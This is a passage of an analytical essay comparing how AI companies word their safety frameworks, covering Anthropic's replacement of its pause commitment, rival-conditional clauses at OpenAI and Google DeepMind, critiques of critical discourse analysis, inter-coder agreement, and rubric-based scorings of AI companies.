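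Version 3.0 had also removed a lower threshold, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may have moved the threshold as its models approached it, or it may have replaced the threshold because it was hard to apply, which is a good reason to write a new one. Against the more suspicious explanation, Anthropic volunteered the difficulty and published a report on the model's sabotage risks the same day.

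In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two documents about the remaining threshold that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In a securities filing, the company said that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace of progress and by "what we expect from future models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one concerns the company's research as a whole and the other a single model.

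But they do expose a gap in the policy. The delay clause applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable *model*, while part of the definition is about the pace of progress, so a reader can't tell from the filing whether this condition has been met. Even if it has, the lead scenario also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The evidence on the threshold is also contestable, because in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen extensive non-public data agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

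### An essay and a delay

Anthropic's other texts can be firmer than its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He then says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has no exception for reckless rivals, so on its face it goes further than the delay clause. But it depends on the company's own belief and sets no threshold or deadline. The essay also has no amendment procedure, so Amodei could change his mind without telling anyone. An auditor should record the sentence, but not treat it as part of the framework.

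In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back *training* by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the *general release* of new advanced models. A company that delays training can still sell its existing models, while one that only pauses release can still train a new model and use it internally. Version 2.2 covered both training and deployment, so an analyst should check the essay to see which one Anthropic meant before comparing the announcement with the old commitment.

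Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. It therefore looks like an example of the freedom that Anthropic described in April, and it shows that a company can pause without a written duty to do so. But Anthropic also chose the length and conditions of the delay itself. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The policy makes the same distinction between what the company wants everyone to do and what it will do alone.

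### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument in version 3.0 is about collective action. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may end up less safe. The least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research".

On a close reading of this passage, "responsible developers" presupposes that a company can decline to pause and still be called responsible, which is part of what critics dispute. The phrase "lose their ability" is also strong, since a company that stopped training new models could still study its existing ones. How much ability it would lose depends on the length of the pause. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay, according to Nolan, but that is little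 evidence of what a pause of several years would do.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) adds practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear moment to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests didn't produce clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards seemed to be more than one company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND had called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" without help from the national security community.

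Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This deserves some credit, because an analyst comparing versions would probably have found such a change harder to detect than an open rewrite.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, offers a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that rigid commitments can push a company towards the wrong actions. Williams and Freund explain one form of this problem, in which staff have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold because doing so would force the company into a costly pause. The old clause may therefore have made the company's risk assessments less honest. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a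 model has crossed the threshold, which would have left the pause in place.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis

Williams and Freund, who write in their own names rather than the Centre's, say their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so under the old clause would have damaged its reputation more. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment but not the new risk reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

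They consider three courses the company could have taken:

- Keep the commitment and actually pause, at the cost of falling behind.
- Keep it and use the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.
- Drop it, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

Williams and Freund prefer the last of these, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

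Their comparison is fair, but comparing the verbs reveals a change it leaves out. They note in a footnote that Anthropic had said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government if it used the old exception. Version 3.0 replaces that commitment with a reporting requirement. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must *describe* the steps it took to encourage regulation. But version 3.0 also adds a check by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if that argument plays a major role in the decision.

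Williams and Freund also suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made regardless of what its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. These would be easier to audit than the two delay scenarios because they don't depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Critics say that Anthropic presented the policy as binding and abandoned it when it became inconvenient. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, which had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

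The published versions settle several parts of this dispute, including whether the old text contained a commitment at all. Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky describing the change as a move away from "implied" unilateral commitments. But Anthropic made the commitment explicitly. The October 2024 entry in its changelog, which still appears at the end of version 3.4, refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

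The commitment was also clearly conditional, at least from October 2024. Karnofsky's "always" is too strong for version 1.0, whose exception covered only extreme emergencies. Critics who describe the later versions as unconditional have overlooked the footnote. Surprisingly, Anthropic has overlooked it too, writing in version 3.0 that the previous policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This overstates how strict the old commitment was and makes the case for replacing it look stronger.

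The texts also show how openly Anthropic announced the change. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic explains that its approach has changed and why. In the changelog, it only calls the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which doesn't contain the word "pause". Karnofsky was more direct, calling the move away from pausing the biggest change, but a reader who relied on the changelog and the announcement would have had to infer it.

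Whether this breaks a promise depends partly on what kind of promise it was. A shop that shortens its returns period in January hasn't broken its December policy, as long as it honours the old terms for December's customers. By that standard, Anthropic would have broken its commitment only if it had trained or released a model without the required safeguards while the old version was in force. The change of wording is not evidence that it did, and in version 3.0 the company says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

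But people may have relied on the original commitment, for instance by joining the company or defending it in public. Some critics recall employees telling them that the policy was binding. Whether those people have a legitimate grievance depends on what Anthropic's staff told them and what they reasonably understood, and establishing that would take testimony. The wording supports the limited judgment that Anthropic made an explicit, conditional commitment, kept the power to amend it, and then replaced it with a weaker one.

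Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. An auditor should code the two documents separately, because a company can weaken a voluntary promise without changing what the law requires of it.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do, and the Future of Life Institute counts both among the companies that have weakened their pledges to pause. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its wording in the accompanying announcement was "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI still described this version of the framework as its foundation in May 2026.

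The word "may" gives OpenAI permission, not a duty, but the company attaches conditions to that permission. It has to confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. An outsider could easily check the public acknowledgement, and could compare the safeguards if both companies published enough about them, but OpenAI alone judges the effect on overall risk.

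OpenAI's clause has the same structure as Anthropic's old one, with strong safeguards as the default and a rival's conduct as grounds for an exception. Its weakness is that one careless rival is enough to justify the exception. If every developer had the same clause, the worst of them could set the standard for the others, which would only have to stay slightly above it. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on how OpenAI applies it. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the exception, since withholding a dangerous capability achieves less when people can already get it elsewhere.

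Google DeepMind's wording is looser. The 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework says that "our adoption of the protocols" it describes may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. If the nominalisation "adoption" is turned back into a verb, the clause means that Google DeepMind may or may not adopt its own protocols. It doesn't specify who will decide, when, or how many other organisations must act first. Unlike OpenAI's clause, it doesn't include a promise to announce the decision or a minimum level of protection.

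Google DeepMind gives a reason similar to Anthropic's: some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant developers use them. It presented such safeguards as industry-wide recommendations a year before Anthropic did. A critic could call this an escape from every commitment in the document, while a defender could call it a candid description of how companies behave under competition. Either way, an outsider would find it very hard to identify an action that contradicted it.

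### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

US charities have to describe their mission in an annual tax return. In its return for 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim pointed out in The Conversation in February 2026 that "safely" was missing, and connected its removal with OpenAI's restructuring into a company that can raise more money from investors.

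The procedure gives a very different result for OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from its mission statement than for Anthropic's policy. The old statement had no trigger, threshold or remedy, and it named nobody to decide whether a product was safe, so OpenAI could have released the same models under either wording. The deletion understandably worried people, but it changed how OpenAI described itself without removing any action that an outsider could have held it to.

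The new sentence is also nearly the same as the mission statement OpenAI has used in its charter since 2018, which omits "safely". The charter deals with safety elsewhere. Somebody may have copied the familiar version into the tax return. An analyst who thinks the deletion reveals a change of attitude would need to explain why OpenAI had already used the shorter wording for years, and would probably need drafts or interviews to show who made the edit and why.

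The same edit removed the phrase about financial return, which received less attention but came closer to a constraint. The phrase described a pressure that was not supposed to affect the organisation's decisions, though it set no measurable limit on profits. OpenAI made the edit while it was changing its structure to attract investment.

A program that counted "safe" and related words would detect OpenAI's edit, but it could easily miss Anthropic's because version 3.0 refers to safety often and still contains the words "will delay".

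## Would another analyst reach the same reading?

Coding Anthropic's policy requires several judgments, such as whether a company that "would strongly consider pausing" has promised anything. If a second analyst answered differently, the company could fairly ask why anyone should believe the first. Linguists and sociologists have debated this problem since the early 1980s, before critical discourse analysis had its present name.

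Two analysts read the same transcripts of medical consultations differently. Fairclough contrasted a "traditional" consultation with an "alternative" one, and took the first doctor's questions as a way of controlling the conversation. *Critical Discourse Analysis and Its Critics* (Breeze, 2011) recounts the objections of Jef Verschueren, who studies how people use language in context and analysed both consultations again. He objected that Fairclough had not considered whether the patients had a specific problem or already knew their doctors. He also pointed out that the second doctor, who said little and waited for the patient to go on, could have been subtly keeping control, or could have been bored.

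### The objections

Stubbs (1997), in *Whorf's Children*, put eleven questions to the field. He thought many of its observations were correct but wanted better evidence for them. He repeats a complaint from the sociologists Sharrock and Anderson that critical linguists look for something in the wrong place, fail to find it, and suggest that somebody is concealing it. An analyst who expects a company to dodge responsibility could make this mistake by reading only a short announcement, finding no named official, and reporting an evasion, when the full policy names one.

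The linguist Henry Widdowson has made similar criticisms for decades. In a chapter of Dontcheva-Navratilova and Povolná's *Discourse Interpretation* (2012), he returns to a headline that Fairclough analysed, "Gorbachev Rolls Back the Red Army". Fairclough had suggested that other wordings, such as "The Soviet Army Gives up 5 Divisions", might carry a different "ideological investment". Widdowson offers eight more, changing "Red Army" to "Soviet Forces", for example, or making the verb passive. An ingenious analyst could find a political meaning in each. If every possible headline would have supported an ideological reading, the actual one is poor evidence of ideology. Similarly, replacing "will" with "may" in a safety policy shows that the meaning would change, but not why the company chose "will" or whether readers notice it.

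Stubbs also argues that a grammatical form has no fixed ideological meaning. A writer may leave the agent out of a passive sentence to hide who acted, but also because the agent is irrelevant, obvious or already mentioned, or to keep the sentence short. Fairclough and Fowler both list forms that are likely to be ideologically significant, but also say that analysts cannot infer ideology mechanically from a text. Stubbs considers these positions contradictory. They are compatible if analysts use the lists only to decide where to look, but then finding a passive does not prove anything by itself.

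Some early work treated such forms as suspicious in themselves. Hodge and Kress held that "transformed" sentences, such as those changed from active to passive, "always involve suppression and/or distortion". Experiments give little support to the related idea that passives are always harder to understand. In 1972 Olson and Filby found that people processed passive sentences faster than active ones when they had already been focusing on the person or thing acted on. A paragraph about safeguards might therefore say "safeguards will be reviewed" because safeguards are its topic.

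The next objection, from Stubbs, is that analysts often present short fragments without saying how they chose them or whether they are typical. Choosing texts in advance helps, but doesn't guarantee a typical sample. Meinhof and Richardson's collection on how the British media portrayed poverty used coverage from ten days in 1991, chosen beforehand. The editors called this sample representative, although they noted that no major event had put poverty on the national agenda in those ten days. Coverage after a government report or a shocking death would have looked different.

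This objection is weaker when the subject is a single safety framework, because an analyst can read all of it. It becomes stronger again if the analyst then quotes three sentences as typical of the whole, or draws conclusions about the industry.

Stubbs's most serious criticism of critical discourse analysis is that its arguments are circular. Suppose an analyst infers from the phrase "responsible scaling" that a company's staff regard ever-larger models as inevitable, then uses that belief to explain the phrase. The only evidence for the belief is the phrase it is meant to explain. Stubbs therefore asks for non-linguistic evidence of beliefs, such as people's behaviour. Breeze rightly objects that it is hard to learn what people think without using language, but interviews with staff would still be separate from the policy and could contradict it.

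Analysts make a similar leap when they infer what readers believe. Widdowson quotes the novelist Doris Lessing, who could receive letters in the same week from three readers of *The Golden Notebook*, one who saw only the war between the sexes in it, another who saw only politics and a third who saw only mental illness. An engineer, a lawyer and a ChatGPT user may also interpret a safety policy differently, although it leaves less room for interpretation than a novel. According to Breeze, critical discourse analysts rarely even ask how to find out what readers take from a text, although media researchers have long studied audiences.

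### Fairclough's replies

In his 1996 reply to Widdowson, Fairclough accepted that a right-wing version of the method was conceivable. He is also open about his own left-wing politics. This answers any suggestion of hidden bias, but not the charge that analysts find what they already believe. If anything, it makes that problem clearer, since a left-wing and a right-wing analyst could apply the same method to one policy and reach opposite conclusions. Breeze argues that declaring a political position doesn't excuse anyone from the need for objectivity.

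The two also disagreed about what entitles an analyst to interpret a text on other people's behalf. In 1989 Fairclough wrote that analysts understand a text by drawing on the same kinds of knowledge, values and assumptions as anyone else, which he called "members' resources", and that at this stage only self-consciousness distinguishes the analyst from the people under study. Haig, in *Some Observations on the Critique of Critical Discourse Analysis*, calls himself a firm supporter of Fairclough's approach but rejects this argument. He says a trained linguist is unlikely to have the same resources as the average reader, and that it would be better to ask readers directly.

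By 1999 Fairclough had taken a more modest position, writing with Lilie Chouliaraki that the method doesn't favor any one understanding of a text and at most supports one explanation of it. This partly answers Widdowson's objection, because the analyst no longer claims to know the one right meaning. But analysts still have to agree on what they are explaining. If two analysts can't agree that a company's wording is evasive, a theory of why companies are evasive won't settle the disagreement.

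In a 2008 exchange with Fairclough, Billig criticised analysts for relying on nominalisations themselves. Fairclough begins his reply by praising Billig for "putting the cat among the pigeons", then wonders whether he should use such metaphors, since people often use them to manipulate others. The joke implies that a linguistic form can be manipulative in one text and harmless in another. That is a fair defence of his own prose, but a company's lawyers could defend the company's nominalisations in the same way. Accepting it also means conceding much of what Stubbs said about the passive.

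Flowerdew (1999) offered another defence in *Description and interpretation in critical discourse analysis*, a response to a different critic. Flowerdew accepts that a text can have more than one reading and requires an analysis to be plausible. That standard is too low for an audit, because two conflicting explanations of the same wording can both be plausible.

The most effective reply was a change in practice. Fairclough's 2000 study of the language of Tony Blair's New Labour used a large body of text and corpus software, much as his critics had recommended. Other analysts, including Wodak and van Dijk, had been working with larger samples since before Stubbs's paper. Larger samples answer the complaint about fragments, at least for those studies, but they can't show what writers believe or what readers understand.

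Breeze thinks some of the criticism goes too far, because close reading of a small sample may be the only way to study one politician or party, and because Widdowson never showed scientifically that analysts pick linguistic features at random. Haig adds that most applied linguists also fail to look for evidence against their own readings, which defends the field's reputation more than its findings. Breeze still concluded, in a survey published 14 years after Stubbs's paper, that the field's theory of how texts affect readers was inadequate.

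### Stubbs's questions applied to De, Lima and Zou

In their study of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, De and colleagues did better than much of the work Stubbs criticised. They used a fixed search, coded every document instead of a few fragments, and published their codebook and copies of the documents. The copies are particularly valuable because critics can still check them if the companies edit or remove the original web pages.

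One of their seven search words was "accountability", and one of their main findings is that the companies leave accountability vague. The search probably did not create that finding, because a page needed only one of the seven words to qualify, and searching for "accountability" should bring up the pages where a company discusses it most fully. If the companies are vague even on those pages, the finding is stronger.

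The words that De and colleagues did not search for are a bigger concern. A company explaining who pays for harm, or how a victim can complain, might write about "liability", "compensation" or "appeals". The researchers would have missed a page that used those words but none of their seven search terms. Companies also usually deal with liability in their terms of service, which are unlikely to rank highly in a search about safety and trust. The study therefore supports the claim that accountability is vague in what these companies publish about *safety*, but it is weaker evidence about everything else they publish.

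The broad definition of safety influenced the result more. De and colleagues openly made accountability part of safety before they began coding, so a company that discussed testing at length but said little about who is accountable for harm was bound to look deficient.

The documents also come from very different periods. OpenAI's charter is from 2018, and Google's paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, is from 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's public release. Another document describes GPT-4, from 2023, as OpenAI's latest model, and the collection continues into 2025. De and colleagues refer to Google's 2019 paper 16 times in their findings, more often than to any other document. It is their source for Google's views on liability and self-regulation, and for the robot that hides dirt under the carpet. Much of what they present as Google's way of talking about generative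 AI therefore predates the chatbots they set out to study.

This mixture is reasonable for studying what a visitor to the companies' websites could have found in July 2025, but it is a problem for studying how companies talk now that they sell chatbots to the public and face possible regulation. Comparing the 2019 paper with Google's 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, which are also in the corpus, would address at least part of this problem by showing whether Google still describes self-regulation in the same way. De and colleagues acknowledge that corporate language about safety changes rapidly and call for studies that follow it over time.

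A smaller puzzle is how De and colleagues ended up with exactly 75 documents after excluding duplicates, broken pages and irrelevant material from the top 25 results for each company. They would have had 75 without excluding any. Some of the documents have numbers above 100, so they probably replaced the rejected pages with others, but they don't explain how in their description of the method.

De and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders in their account of the coding or its limitations. They could have calculated one from the batches that two of them coded independently, before one author coded the rest alone. They describe their approach as interpretivist, and many researchers in that tradition value discussion between coders more than a score. They say that their readings are "situated" and that other researchers can't generalise from them. This is a respectable position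 for an exploratory study, but an auditor who wanted to use the finding on accountability against a particular company would need to show that other people coded the same passages in the same way.

Readers can already check some of the analysis against the published dataset. In their discussion, for example, De and colleagues write that people compare misaligned AI to "containment breaches" and "hazardous-material spills", with both phrases in quotation marks. Neither phrase appears in the passages they quote in their findings, but a reader can search the 75 documents to see whether a company used them.

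The study is also open to Stubbs's objection about readers. De and colleagues argue that corporate communication shapes public expectations, but they did not study the public. They suggest surveys and controlled experiments as future work.

### Testing a reading

The simplest remedy that Stubbs and the other critics propose is to fix the sampling rule before reading anything. For example, a researcher could include every page that three companies listed under "Safety" in 2025 or, if there were more than 300, every third page in order of date. The researcher would publish the rule first and report every exclusion. This would stop anyone from choosing texts that suit the conclusion, as analysts of BP's speeches could do once they knew about the explosion. The findings still might not apply to other years, because 2025 may not be typical.

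Comparing a text with a reference corpus, a large collection of texts that shows ordinary usage, helps to separate the writer's choices from general habits. In a 200-million-word collection of modern English, Stubbs found that "little girl" was nearly 20 times as common as "small girl", while "little boy" was only twice as common as "small boy". This may reveal something about how English speakers regard girls. But an analyst who accused one author of belittling a character by calling her "little" would be blaming that author for a habit common among English speakers.

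For AI companies, the reference corpus might be safety manuals from aviation and nuclear power. Suppose an AI framework has 14 passives without an agent per 1,000 words. If the manuals have about 15, the passives are probably just a feature of technical writing. If they have four, the difference needs explaining, though the count alone can't show whether the cause is evasion or inexperience. Stubbs himself admits that even with a large corpus, the final interpretation remains a personal conviction.

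Researchers can test whether a reading depends on the analyst by having two people code the same sentences blind, so that neither sees the other's answers or knows which company wrote the text. They then calculate an agreement statistic. The best known, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In this invented example, two coders decide whether each of 100 sentences names somebody who must act.

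| | Coder B: names somebody | Coder B: names nobody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: names somebody | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Coder A: names nobody | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 sentences, which sounds good. But each of them answers "somebody" 70% of the time, so even if they answered at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%, of the sentences. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

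κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these coders' agreement was about halfway between the two. Researchers often want at least 0.7 or 0.8 before they rely on a code. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If each coder had answered "somebody" for 90 of 100 sentences and they had agreed on 90 sentences overall, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only about 0.44.

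The 20 disputed sentences are often more useful than the score. If coder A accepted "the company" as naming somebody but coder B wanted a job title, the researchers can write a clearer rule and test it on new sentences. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the coders are right, because two people with the same politics may make the same mistake. Recruiting one coder sympathetic to the companies and one critical of them would help. Researchers should also report kappa separately for each question, since coders may agree almost perfectly on whether a sentence contains "will" and hardly at all on whether it evades responsibility.

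Language models can serve as extra coders, as they did in Zhu's study of policy revisions. To judge the 76% agreement in that study, a reader would also need to know how often each code occurred. With a model, the researcher can easily test whether a company's name affects the coding by submitting the same sentence once with Anthropic's name and once with OpenAI's. But several models may agree because they learned from the same published criticism, and some are products of the companies under study, so people would still need to check a sample.

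Searching for counterexamples takes less work than any of this. An analyst who believes that companies avoid accountability should search the whole corpus for passages where they accept it. One candidate in the collection that De and colleagues assembled is OpenAI's transparency report for 2024, in which the company accounts for its own conduct to outsiders because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it to. The report is only a partial counterexample, because such reports deal mainly with banned accounts and government requests and don't explain harm caused by a model. But it suggests a more precise finding, that OpenAI is clearer about how it polices its users than about how its models affect them.

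Claims about how a policy's wording affects readers need evidence from readers. A researcher could randomly assign 400 people to read one of two versions of a policy, identical except that one says "Appropriate safeguards will be implemented where risks are identified" and the other says "Our safety team will implement appropriate safeguards where it identifies risks". Both groups would then say who has to act, and whether the company would have broken its word if nobody had looked for risks. If the answers were much the same, omitting the agent would have hidden little from these readers, even if a linguist thought otherwise. If far fewer people in the first group could say who was responsible, the analyst would have evidence that the wording matters, and the company would have a good reason to change it.

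## How does it compare with scoring companies against a checklist?

Adding coding rules and agreement checks to discourse analysis makes it more like a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for scoring each one. Several groups have used rubrics to score AI companies. These scores are easier to compare than close readings, but the people who write a rubric decide in advance what to score.

### Three scoring exercises

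In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarking, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 decisions (30 indicators for each of 16 companies) and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then settled the rest.

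In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI applied a stricter standard to a narrower set of texts. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on each, using a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. They gave more weight to criteria they considered more important, and under their rules "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Like Zhu, they left out system cards, but they also left out research papers.

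The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest, with 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and plans for controlling future systems. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to the seven reviewers, who graded the areas closest to their expertise. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the results across areas.

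| Exercise | Evidence | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | What 16 companies had published | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | The frameworks of 12 companies | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers on nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

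OpenAI scored 83% in the White House study and 33% for its framework, but the lower score doesn't mean its conduct got worse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard on promises that were often vague, whereas SaferAI compared young companies with industries that have managed danger for decades. Apple scored 13% partly because it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

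Outsiders can check some of these scores more easily than others. Wang and colleagues published a justification for each of their 480 decisions, and SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasoning. The Future of Life Institute published its evidence but keeps its seven reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether they agreed. This matters near a grade boundary, as when OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded every area, raising about three of those grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+.

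Publishing the details also lets readers catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. They also report that eleven companies scored zero and that the best three earned two points out of three, so the other two must have earned one point each. The correct average is therefore 17%, because the companies earned eight of a possible 48 points.

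### From a rule to a score

One thing SaferAI looked for was a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally, a company would state it in numbers, such as a less than 1% chance of causing more than $500 million of damage in a year. SaferAI used three criteria to measure how close a framework comes: whether it describes a tolerance at least in words, adds a probability, and gives both severity and probability in numbers.

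| Company | Evidence | In words | With a probability | Fully in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and hopes for research on quantifying risks | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | Sets a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | 50% | 0% | 0% |
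| Google DeepMind | Refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it | 10% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's three scores average 20%. This average makes up 80% of its mark for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose the tolerance, for which OpenAI scored zero, leaving a mark of 16%. That mark counts for 35% of one of four equally weighted parts, so OpenAI's definition of severe harm adds about 1.4 percentage points to its total of 33%.

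A company could dispute any step of this scoring. OpenAI got 10% on the second criterion for giving figures without a probability, but xAI got nothing for doing much the same. This may be because xAI's figures cover only deliberate misuse, while the criterion applies to every kind of risk. It is harder to see why Meta deserved 10% for saying it hoped research would improve.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw similar evidence, but they graded each company's framework as a whole. OpenAI's framework received a C+, and nobody outside the panel can tell how much its risk tolerance affected the grade. The institute also borrowed SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, so when both exercises find that frameworks contain too few numbers, the results are not independent.

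A discourse analyst would notice, as SaferAI did, that OpenAI's figures define which harms count as severe but not what probability of those harms the company would accept. The analyst would also ask where the figures come from. In a separate compliance document, Anthropic uses the same figures for deaths and damage as OpenAI's 2026 legal framework and calls them statutory thresholds, so a reader who gave Anthropic credit for them would be rewarding it for repeating the law.

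The analyst could also question the category of "risk tolerance" itself, because the term presupposes that a company may decide how much danger other people should face. One of SaferAI's criteria does cover whether a company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators, but it carries less than 1% of the total weight. Someone who thinks public consent is central to safety would weight it far more heavily, and the scores can't show which weighting is right.

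### What a total can hide

The Future of Life Institute faulted four companies, including Anthropic, for retreating from pledges to pause, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework received a B-, the highest grade in that area. Both judgments can be right, because the most detailed framework in the industry can still be weaker than its predecessor. But a reader who looked only at the grades would miss the retreat, which is one of the report's most important findings.

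The weights in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* have a similar effect. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the old pause commitment, and gave it 50% on the criterion for halting development. That criterion makes up 20% × 65% × 25% = 3.25% of the total. If SaferAI gave version 3.0 0% on that criterion and changed no other score, Anthropic's total would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, although many people consider dropping the old pause commitment the most significant change any company has made to its framework.

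On the same criterion, two differently worded commitments received the same score. OpenAI scored 50% for a commitment to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, and xAI scored 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". An analyst of modality would rate these very differently, because OpenAI has accepted a duty while xAI has only given itself permission. SaferAI itself describes xAI's wording as heavily hedged in its comments, which is hard to reconcile with the score it gave.

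Yes-or-no scores have a different weakness because they don't show how a company earned each point. Companies averaged 92.2% on the White House commitment to watermark audio and images, the highest average for any commitment. But Wang and colleagues explain that many companies satisfied it only because they don't make audio or image models. Only eight of the 16 companies make such models. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

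Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because they wanted a consistent baseline. That makes the companies easier to compare, but the point Meta received shows only that it did something for children. A discourse analyst would probably focus on the contradiction, but would then have trouble saying whether Meta did better or worse than Google.

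### Who chooses the categories

Rubrics are good at finding omissions that their authors expected. None of the twelve frameworks contains a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so every company scored 0% on that criterion. A discourse analyst could easily miss this, because comparing similar texts doesn't reveal a topic that all of them leave out.

But a checklist misses any omission that its writers didn't think of. None of SaferAI's 65 criteria covers whether an injured person can get an explanation or compensation, which is close to the gap in accountability that De and colleagues found by reading companies' public documents. SaferAI might reply that compensation belongs in terms of service or in law, not in a framework for preventing catastrophes. That is a reasonable boundary, but readers should know that it is a choice.

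The Future of Life Institute has changed what its index covers. The summer 2026 edition was the first with indicators for military use and for how companies respond to major safety incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. In the new edition, reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but credited its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reviewers can also question categories in their comments, and one objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities".

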